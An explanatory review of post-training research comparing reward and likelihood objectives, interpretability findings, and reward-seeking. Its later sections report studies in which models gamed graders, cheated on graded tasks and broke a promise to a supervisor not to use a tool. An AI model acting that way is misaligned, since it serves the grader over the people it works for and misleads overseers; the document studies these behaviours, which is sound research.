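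## Experiments that train the same model by reward and by likelihood

Several groups have tested whether an engineer could replace reward maximisation with loss minimisation, or the reverse, and get an equally good model. They trained the same network in different ways and kept as much else fixed as they could. Jiang and colleagues come close to treating the two as equivalent when they write that using both objectives "ultimately collapses to the RL objective", where RL is reinforcement learning. But in the same passage they recommend reinforcement-learning techniques for coping with new problems and supervised training for memorising knowledge, which makes little sense if the two have the same effects.

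### Classifying photographs

Tajwar and colleagues, in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image classifier from random starting parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This task allows training by either cross-entropy or reward. One version minimised cross-entropy on the labels. The others guessed a class many times for each photograph and received a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. These versions used plain REINFORCE, GRPO or MaxRL. MaxRL's objective approaches the log-likelihood as the number of samples grows. All versions used the same network, the same photographs and 20 passes through the data.

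Cross-entropy training improved steadily, while REINFORCE hardly improved. After 1,500 steps of REINFORCE, the network still gave the right class a probability below 0.3 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for an untrained network. MaxRL matched cross-entropy once it had at least 1,024 guesses per photograph. GRPO also improved with more guesses but stayed behind both.

REINFORCE and MaxRL learn from the same right and wrong guesses, so a lack of information can't explain why REINFORCE did worse. If one guess in 1,024 is right, both methods update the network in the same direction, but MaxRL's update is 1,024 times as large. When training starts, nearly every photograph has the same tiny pass rate, so the difference is mostly one of step size. REINFORCE might have started learning with a much higher learning rate. Tajwar and colleagues tried rates up to ten times the one they settled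 on, which is far short of a thousandfold increase. They also caution that the failure may be due to starting from an untrained network.

With suitable weights, reward training can reproduce the result of cross-entropy training, but here it took about a thousand guesses to replace one label.

### Mazes and mathematics

The same group then studied tasks that may have many right answers. These experiments compare reward methods with each other, so they test how to weight questions, not whether to train on rewards or labels.

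The results depend on how many attempts a model gets. Suppose one model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while another has a 50 per cent chance of solving each one. Both score 50 per cent with one attempt. With 16 attempts per question, the first model still solves half of the questions and the second solves practically all of them. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, or coverage.

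For the maze task, a network with about 3 million parameters first learned the format from examples of correct routes, then trained on a million different mazes. For the mathematics task, a language model with 360 million parameters went through the same set of school word problems 50 times. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved. In these runs, PKPO, a method by Walder and Karkhanis, directly maximises the chance of success within 16 attempts.

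| Task | Method | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts (mazes) or 1,024 (word problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | GRPO | 39.6 | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| Mazes | PKPO | 74.5 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| Mazes | MaxRL | 84.4 | 92.2 | 94.3 |
| Word problems | GRPO | 29.3 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| Word problems | PKPO | 30.7 | 53.6 | 75.9 |
| Word problems | MaxRL | 33.2 | 60.3 | 83.4 |

MaxRL beat PKPO on success within 16 attempts, even though PKPO trains for exactly that measure. It also beat a version of REINFORCE on success in a single attempt, which REINFORCE maximises. Training directly for a measure doesn't guarantee the best score on it, because the objective also affects how easily training makes progress.

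The result also depends on how long the models are trained. On the word problems, GRPO reached its best single-attempt score after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30, so a shorter experiment would have favoured GRPO.

In their largest test, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics questions. On four mathematics tests, MaxRL did about as well as GRPO or better when the models had one attempt at each question. With a perfect checker to pick out right answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same coverage.

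### Summaries learned from the same comparisons

Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, training a policy directly on human comparisons gives the same result as training a reward model on them and then using it to train the policy. They tested this theorem with comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts.

The offline version fitted the language model to the comparisons with DPO. The online version first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. Both versions used the same loss and settings and differed only in where the pairs came from.

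The online version did better, with GPT-4o as the judge. When Swamy and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller fractions of the human data, its win rate stayed about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline version's. After offline training, a round of online training improved the model more than a second offline pass with the same number of steps. Online training also did better when they measured the regularised likelihood directly, without GPT-4o.

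Since the online version had no extra human judgements, Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for its better results. One is that feedback on a model's own answers is inherently more useful. This explanation lacks a mechanism, because the reward model that ranks those answers learned from the old comparisons. In principle, one could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling any answers.

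Another possible explanation for the gap is that offline training fails to keep the model close to its starting point. But earlier researchers added an explicit penalty for drifting away, and this did not fully close the gap. Both versions in this experiment also used the same form of regularisation.

Online samples might also make the optimisation easier, just as extra numbers make a sudoku quicker to solve even if the original numbers already determine the answer. If this were the reason, more online samples should help. But when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of posts used for online training, the win rate barely changed.

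Perhaps reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. To test this, the group used only summaries written by a single model, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred ones. A round of online training still improved the model trained offline.

The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. A separate reward model judged summaries more accurately than a policy's log-probabilities did, and it was better at picking the best of several new summaries. But it was also more accurate on familiar kinds of summary, even though both networks had the same starting point and data, so it remains unclear why judging was easier to learn.

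Swamy and colleagues' own explanation, which their maze example illustrates, is that a rule for recognising good answers is simpler than a rule for producing them and so takes fewer comparisons to learn. They call this a generation-verification gap. In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked summaries about as well as a reward model of the language model's size.

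This explanation predicts that the online advantage will vanish when judging is as hard as writing. One test asked for summaries of only two words, and the advantage shrank to at most about 1 percentage point. Another replaced the human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that essentially counts how many words of a human-written reference appear in the summary in the same order. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. The online round did not improve the score, even though a further offline pass still raised it slightly.

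These predictions could have failed, so the generation-verification gap has better support than its rivals. The ROUGE-L result has another possible explanation. A reward model that has no access to the references for new posts scores outputs inaccurately, so it would not help however easy or hard the outputs were to write. The theory also predicts that the gap will disappear with enough human comparisons, but the data set was probably far too small to show this.

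### One loss with different data schedules

Song and colleagues also kept the loss fixed and changed the data. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of general text, worked solutions to logic puzzles, and its own attempts at new puzzles. The staged version used these sources one after another. The unified version mixed the worked solutions into the last part of pretraining and, in most runs, kept using them during reinforcement learning. Both versions used MaxRL for reinforcement learning, with the same number of updates and samples in that phase.

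The best unified schedule ended with higher accuracy than the best staged one, including on puzzles larger than any in training. With an intermediate amount of computing, however, staged training was more accurate on puzzles of the sizes used in training. Before reinforcement learning began, the staged model also did better on the basic puzzles, but it finished behind. A test taken after the supervised phase was therefore a poor guide to which model would gain more from rewards.

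A second experiment trained a model with 760 million parameters on mathematics, while drawing up to 5 per cent of the training tokens from a general mixture of web text, mathematics and code. Raising this share lowered accuracy in coding and, slightly, in mathematics, but the largest shares gave the highest coverage in mathematics. When all the models were then trained on coding, those that had been trained on a mixture started lower than the staged model but overtook it on both coding tests.

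The staged and unified versions share a likelihood loss, so comparing them can't show whether likelihood is better than reward. In a smaller, more relevant comparison from the same study, Song and colleagues ran REINFORCE and MaxRL on the same mixture, with 2 per cent general material. REINFORCE was more accurate in mathematics and on two science tests, while MaxRL had higher coverage in mathematics. MaxRL's single-attempt advantage on mazes and word problems is therefore not universal. Its coverage advantage has held up better, as one would expect from an objective that gives more weight to hard questions.

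Both experiments were small. The results for the puzzles average two runs per configuration, and the best schedule was chosen from several.

### Memorising and generalising

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). The idea is that a model trained on given solutions learns their surface pattern, while one trained on rewards learns the task. For example, a model might learn a card game in which a king counts as 10, and then have to play with kings that count as 13. A model that has only learned to copy would still count them as 10.

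Chu and colleagues used synthetic tasks, and others soon reported a similar pattern in mathematics. But *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that such comparisons often change several things at once. Some use supervised answers of uneven quality, and many use small or old base models. Many also measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, which is different from whether it can apply a new ability more widely.

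*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the apparent memorising to the wording of the training prompts. If every example has the same instructions, the model sticks to what those instructions meant in training, even after the rules change. When Lin and colleagues varied the prompts and included written reasoning in the answers, supervised models matched or beat models trained by reinforcement learning, both under changed instructions and on harder problems.

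Differences in the amount of data can also confound the comparison. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run samples eight answers to each of 10,000 questions and goes through the questions ten times. If half of the 800,000 answers are correct, the model learns from 400,000 correct solutions. A supervised data set with one solution per question contains only 10,000. If the reinforcement-learning model generalises better, that may be because it trained on 40 times as many correct solutions.

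Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, corrected for this with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Supervised training generalised much better once it had as many correct answers as reinforcement learning. It generalised as well as reinforcement learning when it had as many answers as the total number of reinforcement learning samples. It did better than reinforcement learning when the answers came from a careful mixture of sources instead of a single larger model.

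These results refute the slogan as a general claim about objectives. The slogan may still describe common practice, because reinforcement learning automatically produces a large and varied set of solutions, while a supervised data set has that variety only if someone includes it.

### Forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues argued, also in 2025, that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less of what it already knew. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*. They trained copies of one model on different tasks, then merged two copies by combining their parameter changes. If the changes interfere with each other, the merged model loses some of its skill.

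Logical puzzles make the fairest comparison, because supervised training and reinforcement learning gave nearly the same score before merging. One merging method lowered the score from 86.2 to 35.8 after supervised training, and from 85.2 to 64.6 after reinforcement learning. Simple averaging of the parameters lowered the scores to 30.8 and 37.8 respectively, a much smaller difference.

Ren and colleagues also measured how far training on mathematics moved the model's parameters. The distance was 6.5 for ordinary supervised training, 2.36 for rejection fine-tuning and 0.78 for reinforcement learning. Rejection fine-tuning samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest with the usual supervised loss. Using the model's own answers therefore cut the distance to a little over a third, and switching from the supervised loss to reinforcement learning cut that shorter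 distance to about a third. On these figures, the source of the data and how training weights it matter about equally.

The weighting has this effect because reinforcement learning stops changing a model once it succeeds reliably. If all eight answers to a question are correct, subtracting the average score makes the update zero. A supervised loss keeps raising the probability of the given answer even when the model would have answered correctly with different wording.

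A model that changes less can still lose old abilities. In Song and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the staged model became worse at predicting general text. A KL penalty reduced this decline, but the penalties that helped most also made the model substantially worse at mathematics. Mixing in general text preserved more of the old ability and harmed mathematics less, so a likelihood loss on suitable data can also protect old abilities.

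### Sharpening and new abilities

In 2025, Yue and colleagues also questioned whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. They found that base models could solve more problems than their reinforcement-trained versions if both had many attempts and a perfect checker. On this account, training mostly raises the probability of solutions the model could already find, while the model loses some of the rarer ones.

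Tajwar and colleagues saw the same pattern with GRPO. As training on the word problems went on, most questions moved towards a pass rate of 0 or 1, and coverage fell below the original model's. But they attribute this to the weighting, because MaxRL kept a broad range of pass rates and had higher coverage than the original model for much of its training.

They also gave three versions of the 4-billion-parameter model 4,096 attempts at each of 30 questions from a mathematics competition. The base model and the GRPO version each solved 23 at least once, and the MaxRL version solved 27, including three that neither of the others solved. Those three are limited evidence of new ability, because the MaxRL version rarely solved them. Tajwar and colleagues analysed 15 correct answers from its 12,288 attempts at those questions, a success rate of about 0.12 per cent. A model with a quarter of that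 rate would still have a 29 per cent chance of failing all 4,096 attempts at a question. However, the base model gave the correct answers much lower probabilities than a sample of its own wrong answers, which suggests that the correct answers were unusual for it.

A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so training can only change how likely each answer is. Raising a success rate from one in a billion to one in two would technically be sharpening, but for anyone using the model it would be a new ability. It is more useful to ask what the model must already contain for training to build on.

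In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled this by teaching a model its methods. Their task is arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, which wrap around like the hours on a clock, with scrambled symbols in place of the digits. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. In one example, adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3. Working backwards, 3 − 1 is 2, and 2 − 3 wraps around to 10.

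Some copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned only to work forwards, others learned only to work backwards, and others were shown both methods in random order. All were then trained on longer problems with GRPO. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backward-only ones at about 50 per cent. Models trained on both methods reached at least 95 per cent in all three runs, mainly because they learned which method suits which problem. They also became more accurate at carrying out the methods. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge.

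This supports the sharpening view, but it also shows how much sharpening can achieve. Before reward training, the models with both methods chose between them at random, and no supervised example had shown them how to choose. The experiment covers only one small model and one artificial task, with at most 1,000 training steps and a KL penalty that discouraged large changes in the model's outputs, so it doesn't rule out that longer training produces new methods. Tajwar and colleagues' review of the field mentions two studies that support this possibility. In one, training on a variety of puzzles raised coverage on a new task, and in the other, models learned new skills by combining old ones.

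### The source of the data and the limits of a score

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies training methods by who produced the text a model learns from, instead of by objective. Text from elsewhere can show a model behaviour that it would hardly ever produce itself, while training on its own text can correct the mistakes it actually makes. This division fits the experiments better than the one between reward and loss, since Swamy and colleagues found a large difference between two runs with the same loss. But the experiments also need to be classified by how they weight examples, because REINFORCE and MaxRL had very different results on ImageNet with the same source of data.

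Such comparisons can identify what makes a model score higher, but a score does not show how the model gets its answers. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested their models on short problems before training them with rewards. The forward-only models and those that could use both methods got about 80 per cent right. The forward-only models were almost perfect on one type of problem and weak on the other. The models that could use both methods picked one at random and were often stuck with the less suitable one. The researchers could distinguish the two groups of models by sorting the problems by type and reading the models' written working. Even the working isn't conclusive evidence of understanding, because the steps a model writes may differ from the computation that produces its answer.

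## What training leaves inside the network

Researchers with a copy of a network can read every parameter and every activation (the intermediate numbers the network calculates for each input), so they don't have to rely on the model's written reasoning. Working out what these numbers do is harder. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to translate networks into steps a person can follow, has had its most complete success with a very small task.

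### How a network learned to add on a clock

The task is modular addition, the wrap-around arithmetic that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind present-day language models, on some entries from the tables for operations of this kind and tested them on the rest. In one run, on modular division, the network got nearly all the training entries right within about 1,000 steps but failed on the others until close to a million steps. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking and found that smaller training sets required more steps.

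The training score was almost perfect throughout the wait, so it couldn't show what had changed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found out by reverse-engineering a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. They had trained it on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums.

The network turned out to treat numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with two identities from trigonometry:

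$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 270 degrees, and −0.866 and 0.5 for 150 degrees. The formulas give 0.5 and 0.866, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

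A lead of 0.13 over the neighbours is small, and with 113 numbers on the clock it would be only about 0.0015. The network widens the lead by repeating the calculation with rotations of other sizes. If each hour is a turn of 150 degrees, for example, 9 + 5 still lands on 2, but 1 and 3 now score −0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for anything else. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five rotations. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) derives suitable weights for a simpler network analytically and compares the scores to waves that reinforce one another only at the right answer.

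Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the calculation. The network failed without the five rotations, but its answers improved when the other frequencies were deleted. They could then measure how much of the trigonometric method was present at any point in training. The network memorised its examples in roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually built the trigonometric method, although it still failed on new sums. In the last phase it removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that test performance jumps in this phase because the memorised answers had been outweighing the calculated ones.

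The training loss was therefore near zero both when the network relied on memorised answers and when it calculated them. Nobody could have told which it was doing from the training objective and its value alone.

### Why the method changed

Something must have caused the network to switch from memorising to calculating after the loss had almost vanished. Nanda and colleagues' training also penalised large parameters, a common practice known as weight decay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that a memorised table needs larger parameters as the number of examples grows, while the trigonometric method does not. With enough examples, the network can therefore produce equally confident answers with smaller parameters by calculating. The paper also made a surprising prediction, which experiments confirmed, that a network that has learned to calculate should go back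 to memorising if its training continues on a small enough set of examples.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because *Grokking modular arithmetic* reports the same late jump without it. The paper attributes the jump to the small training loss that remains, which past a certain point can only be lowered by learning the right features. Both accounts qualify the claim that the objective favours neither method. The claim holds for "minimise the error" alone, but the full training setup, including the weight penalty, the amount of data and the last small reductions in loss, does favour one of them.

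Even networks that calculate use different methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two that Zhong and colleagues found in 2023. They named the method above the clock algorithm and the other the pizza algorithm. The pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers on the clock face instead of multiplying cosines and sines. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies on the line that runs from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock, and so do the midpoints between 0 and 2 and between 11 and 3. Every pair that adds to 2 has its midpoint on this line, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), one network can also run several algorithms in parallel.

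Whether these variants count as one mechanism or several depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are all instances of a single, more general algorithm. A table of memorised sums is not one of these variants, so the distinction between memorising and calculating remains.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large language model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do in school. Its ability to add and its ability to explain addition had different origins, which matters for any test of understanding that relies on explanations.

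### A board inside a game-playing network

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move in the board game Othello, a richer task than addition. In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so one move can change many squares. The training data were millions of lists of legal moves, such as "D3, C5", and did not include the board or the rules. The model was trained to minimise cross-entropy, the same objective used for language models.

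The network's top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This copy still predicted legal moves almost perfectly in games that began with the excluded move.

Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads some fact from a network's activations, and it identified the state of a square correctly about 98 per cent of the time. But the network might not use this information, so they changed the activations until the probe read a disc as having the other colour, and let the network continue. Measured against the edited board, its predicted moves now had about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 when they left the activations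 alone. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe was enough if it classified pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. The network predicts moves for both players, so whether a piece belongs to the player about to move matters more than its colour.

These edits are good evidence for a world model, and they go further than the theorem that general agents must contain one, because they show that the network's predictions depend on the model. But the network's model of the board may be less complete than the edits suggest. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested what a trained network carries over to new tasks by giving it a small amount of data from a new task and examining how it extrapolated. A network that represents the full board should extrapolate differently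 for two positions with different discs. Othello networks instead tended to extrapolate according to which moves were legal next, so they were likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

These findings are compatible. The network can track discs well enough to predict moves, while new learning builds mainly on the distinctions its training rewarded. Its model of the board would then be good for predicting moves but poorly suited to other purposes.

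### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main example comes from physics. Johannes Kepler described the ellipses in which planets move, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Kepler's description is enough to predict where a planet will be next, but Newton's law also covers tides, falling apples and spacecraft.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position, and its predictions were very accurate. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet, which should have been easy if the network had been using something like Newton's law. But the forces it produced were wrong, and when they searched for a formula that fitted them, they got nonsensical laws that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. *From Kepler to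 Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational force did not appear in the network's internal representations even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the mechanism a physicist would want, though it leaves open that the network had some other regular description of orbits. A student who knew only Kepler's laws would also fail a test on forces. *From Kepler to Newton* demonstrated this distinction with networks that predicted positions as continuous quantities and trained on slightly noisy inputs. Networks that could use a long record of past positions fitted ellipses, while those that could use only the immediate past came to represent forces. A planet's position and velocity at one moment, together with the force, determine how it moves next, whereas fitting an ellipse takes a longer stretch of the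 orbit. The task was prediction in both cases, and the network's design determined whether it learned to fit ellipses or represent forces.

Vafa and colleagues found that models with better scores on their test also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on the same underlying world. If understanding includes applying what one knows to new cases, a system's internal mechanism affects how much it understands, even when performance on the original task doesn't show the difference. Such measurements can't settle the philosophical question of whether intelligence requires any particular mechanism.

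### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares networks that produce the same outputs. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its brightness, so running it over every point draws a picture. One set came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and a program bred new ones by making small random changes to the networks behind them. Over many generations, visitors arrived at pictures such as a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout, starting from random parameters, to reproduce the skull.

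The two skulls looked alike, but varying one parameter at a time changed them in different ways. In the bred network, changing a single parameter could open the jaw or close an eye and still leave a recognisable face. In the trained network, most changes distorted the whole image without any pattern. Kumar and colleagues call its organisation fractured, because it stores what should be one piece of information, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected places. They also call it entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can match in everything an observer sees and still differ in what happens after an intervention.

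Kumar and colleagues propose that conventional training tends to produce this kind of organisation, even in large models. The skull example is only limited evidence for this. A network trained to draw one fixed picture gains nothing from being able to move the jaw, whereas Picbreeder's visitors kept selecting networks whose random variations were worth looking at. Large models train on enormous numbers of related cases, where a shared representation can help, as it did in modular addition.

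A study of a large language model suggests a more orderly internal structure. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. About 90 per cent seemed to have one main job, and only 2 to 4 per cent looked like arbitrary mixtures. The essay's broader conclusion is that neurons are a good unit for understanding whole networks, which Africa describes as a working hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues anticipate this kind of evidence and object that studies of single neurons can miss problems in how the whole network is organised. Even if a neuron has one clear job, the network can still be fractured if a hundred other neurons do the same job separately in other contexts. To test Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis on a language model, researchers would have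 to change a piece of knowledge in one place and see whether everything that depends on it changes too.

### Does a trained policy pursue its reward?

The objective also does not determine what, if anything, a trained system pursues. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes a policy without becoming its aim. Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean a system that reliably prefers reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

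In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons in future and leave the rubbish on the floor. A robot whose decisions aim at clean floors therefore has a reason not to press the button.

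Turner argues that training that selects for high reward need not produce systems that aim at reward, because it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training that selects for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness, yet people mostly pursue food, friendship and other things that used to go with it. Some theorems guarantee a reward-maximising policy, but only if the learner explores everything, and no system in the real world tries every action, including the fatal ones.

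In the comments below the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that for a system that understands its situation well, "do what will be rewarded" tends to score higher than "complete the task", so gradient descent should come to favour it. The advantage would disappear only if reward matched the task perfectly during training, which Christiano considered an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that with human raters, a system can almost always score a little better by working out what the raters will like. For example, if raters pass 3 per cent of broken programs, a policy that can predict which ones they will pass gains reward that an honest programmer misses.

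Steven Byrnes took a position between the two and would have weakened Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily". A system whose early rewards all coincide with finished tasks might come to want to finish tasks, to get the reward, or both. If it came to want to finish tasks and was clever enough, it might avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, thought the basic point was already in that paper.

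Turner had already conceded that a very broad set of training tasks might reinforce reward-focused thinking in many ways at once, and that the analysis did not cover reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Developers now train their strongest models under both conditions.

### Testing a model's response to its grader

A model that aims at reward and one that aims at the task behave identically as long as the grader rewards the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught models false information about what the grader rewards in order to tell the two apart. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences.

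The experiments began with harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model was trained on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers single quotes and the users prefer double. Another copy was trained on the reverse. The preferences had to conflict because, in early trials with a single preference, models inferred that if one authority liked a style, the others probably did too. The difference between the two copies' habits shows which authority's preference has more influence.

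The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to distinguish users from the grader in the model trained to please users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model.

They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. From the earliest stage to the latest, the influence of the grader's preferences grew on average across 14 sets of programming tasks, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

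The most telling experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The invented documents in the right-hand column also describe OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished, yet the late model left it unfinished 91 per cent of the time. This comes close to meeting Turner's test of choosing reward over the task. Part of that figure comes from the discussion of honesty in all the documents, since both versions of the early model broke far fewer promises after training on them. But this can't explain why the gap between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage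 points.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit for reward, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore contributed to the reward, just as the Othello network's representation of the board contributed to its moves.

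None of this makes reward-seeking inevitable. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The tendency can also depend on the situation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on tasks chosen because they gave it opportunities to cheat. The model went on to cheat on other graded tasks. It was no worse than the ordinary model at refusing to help with a terrorist plot, unless the prompt included a notice that a grader would score the answer and the grader was plainly visible.

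Turner was right that high reward in training doesn't imply a policy that aims at reward, as Olmo 3 illustrates. The o3 results count against the stronger expectation that reward would be at most a secondary aim. In that run, at least on the tasks tested, the grader's preferences came to outweigh those of the people the model was supposed to serve.

### How a trait spreads during training

Whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking may depend on measurable features of training. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and test it on several models and training methods. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same problem with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection.

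An example shows how a trait can spread even though no one rewards it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and a checker marks only the final number. Half of the answers begin with a heading, and 40 of those are correct, compared with 20 of the other 50. If the model then learns to answer exactly as its correct answers did, headings will appear in 40 out of 60 answers, or 67 per cent instead of 50. The Price equation gives the same increase:

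$$\Delta \bar t=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t,r)}{\bar r}=\frac{0.4-0.5\times0.6}{0.6}\approx0.17$$

Here t is 1 for an answer with a heading and 0 otherwise, r is the reward, and the bars denote averages. If no answer had a heading, the covariance would be zero and headings could not spread, even if they would have been useful. In simulations from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, the equation closely tracked such changes over repeated GRPO updates.

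How often a model already shows a behaviour therefore matters as much as how strongly that behaviour is rewarded. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch pushes a behaviour in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its average advantage. A behaviour that appears in half of all answers with an advantage of 0.2 gets ten times the push of one that appears in 1 per cent of answers with an advantage of 1. Together, the two quantities predicted how behaviours changed during reinforcement learning better than initial frequency alone.

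Reward-seeking is rare at first in most models, but it has the advantage of working on every kind of task. If training rewards 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind can be reinforced by at most 100 of those rewards, while a strategy that works for all ten can be reinforced by all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the habit's maximum falls to ten. Van der Weij and colleagues therefore predict that more varied training, with the same total computing, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. In the simple mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety can compensate for even a very low initial probability of reward-seeking.

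This gives Turner's remark about broad training a quantitative form. The prediction isn't specific to reward-seeking, because reading the instructions carefully also works across environments. Which general strategy the model ends up with depends on which ones it already uses and how often the grader's scoring differs from what the instructions ask for.

### Searches that networks carry out themselves

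A policy can respond to its grader without comparing options. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it runs an internal search. Some trained networks come close to meeting this criterion.

The clearest case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues built the network in 2019 without any planning component and trained it only on reward, though it could run several rounds of internal calculation before each move. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues used probes to show that the network represents the direction in which it will later push a box off each square. These representations form a route, which the network extends forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and revises when part of it doesn't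 work. Editing the representations made the network follow a different route. The network also solved more levels when it had extra time to calculate before its first move, as one would expect of a search.

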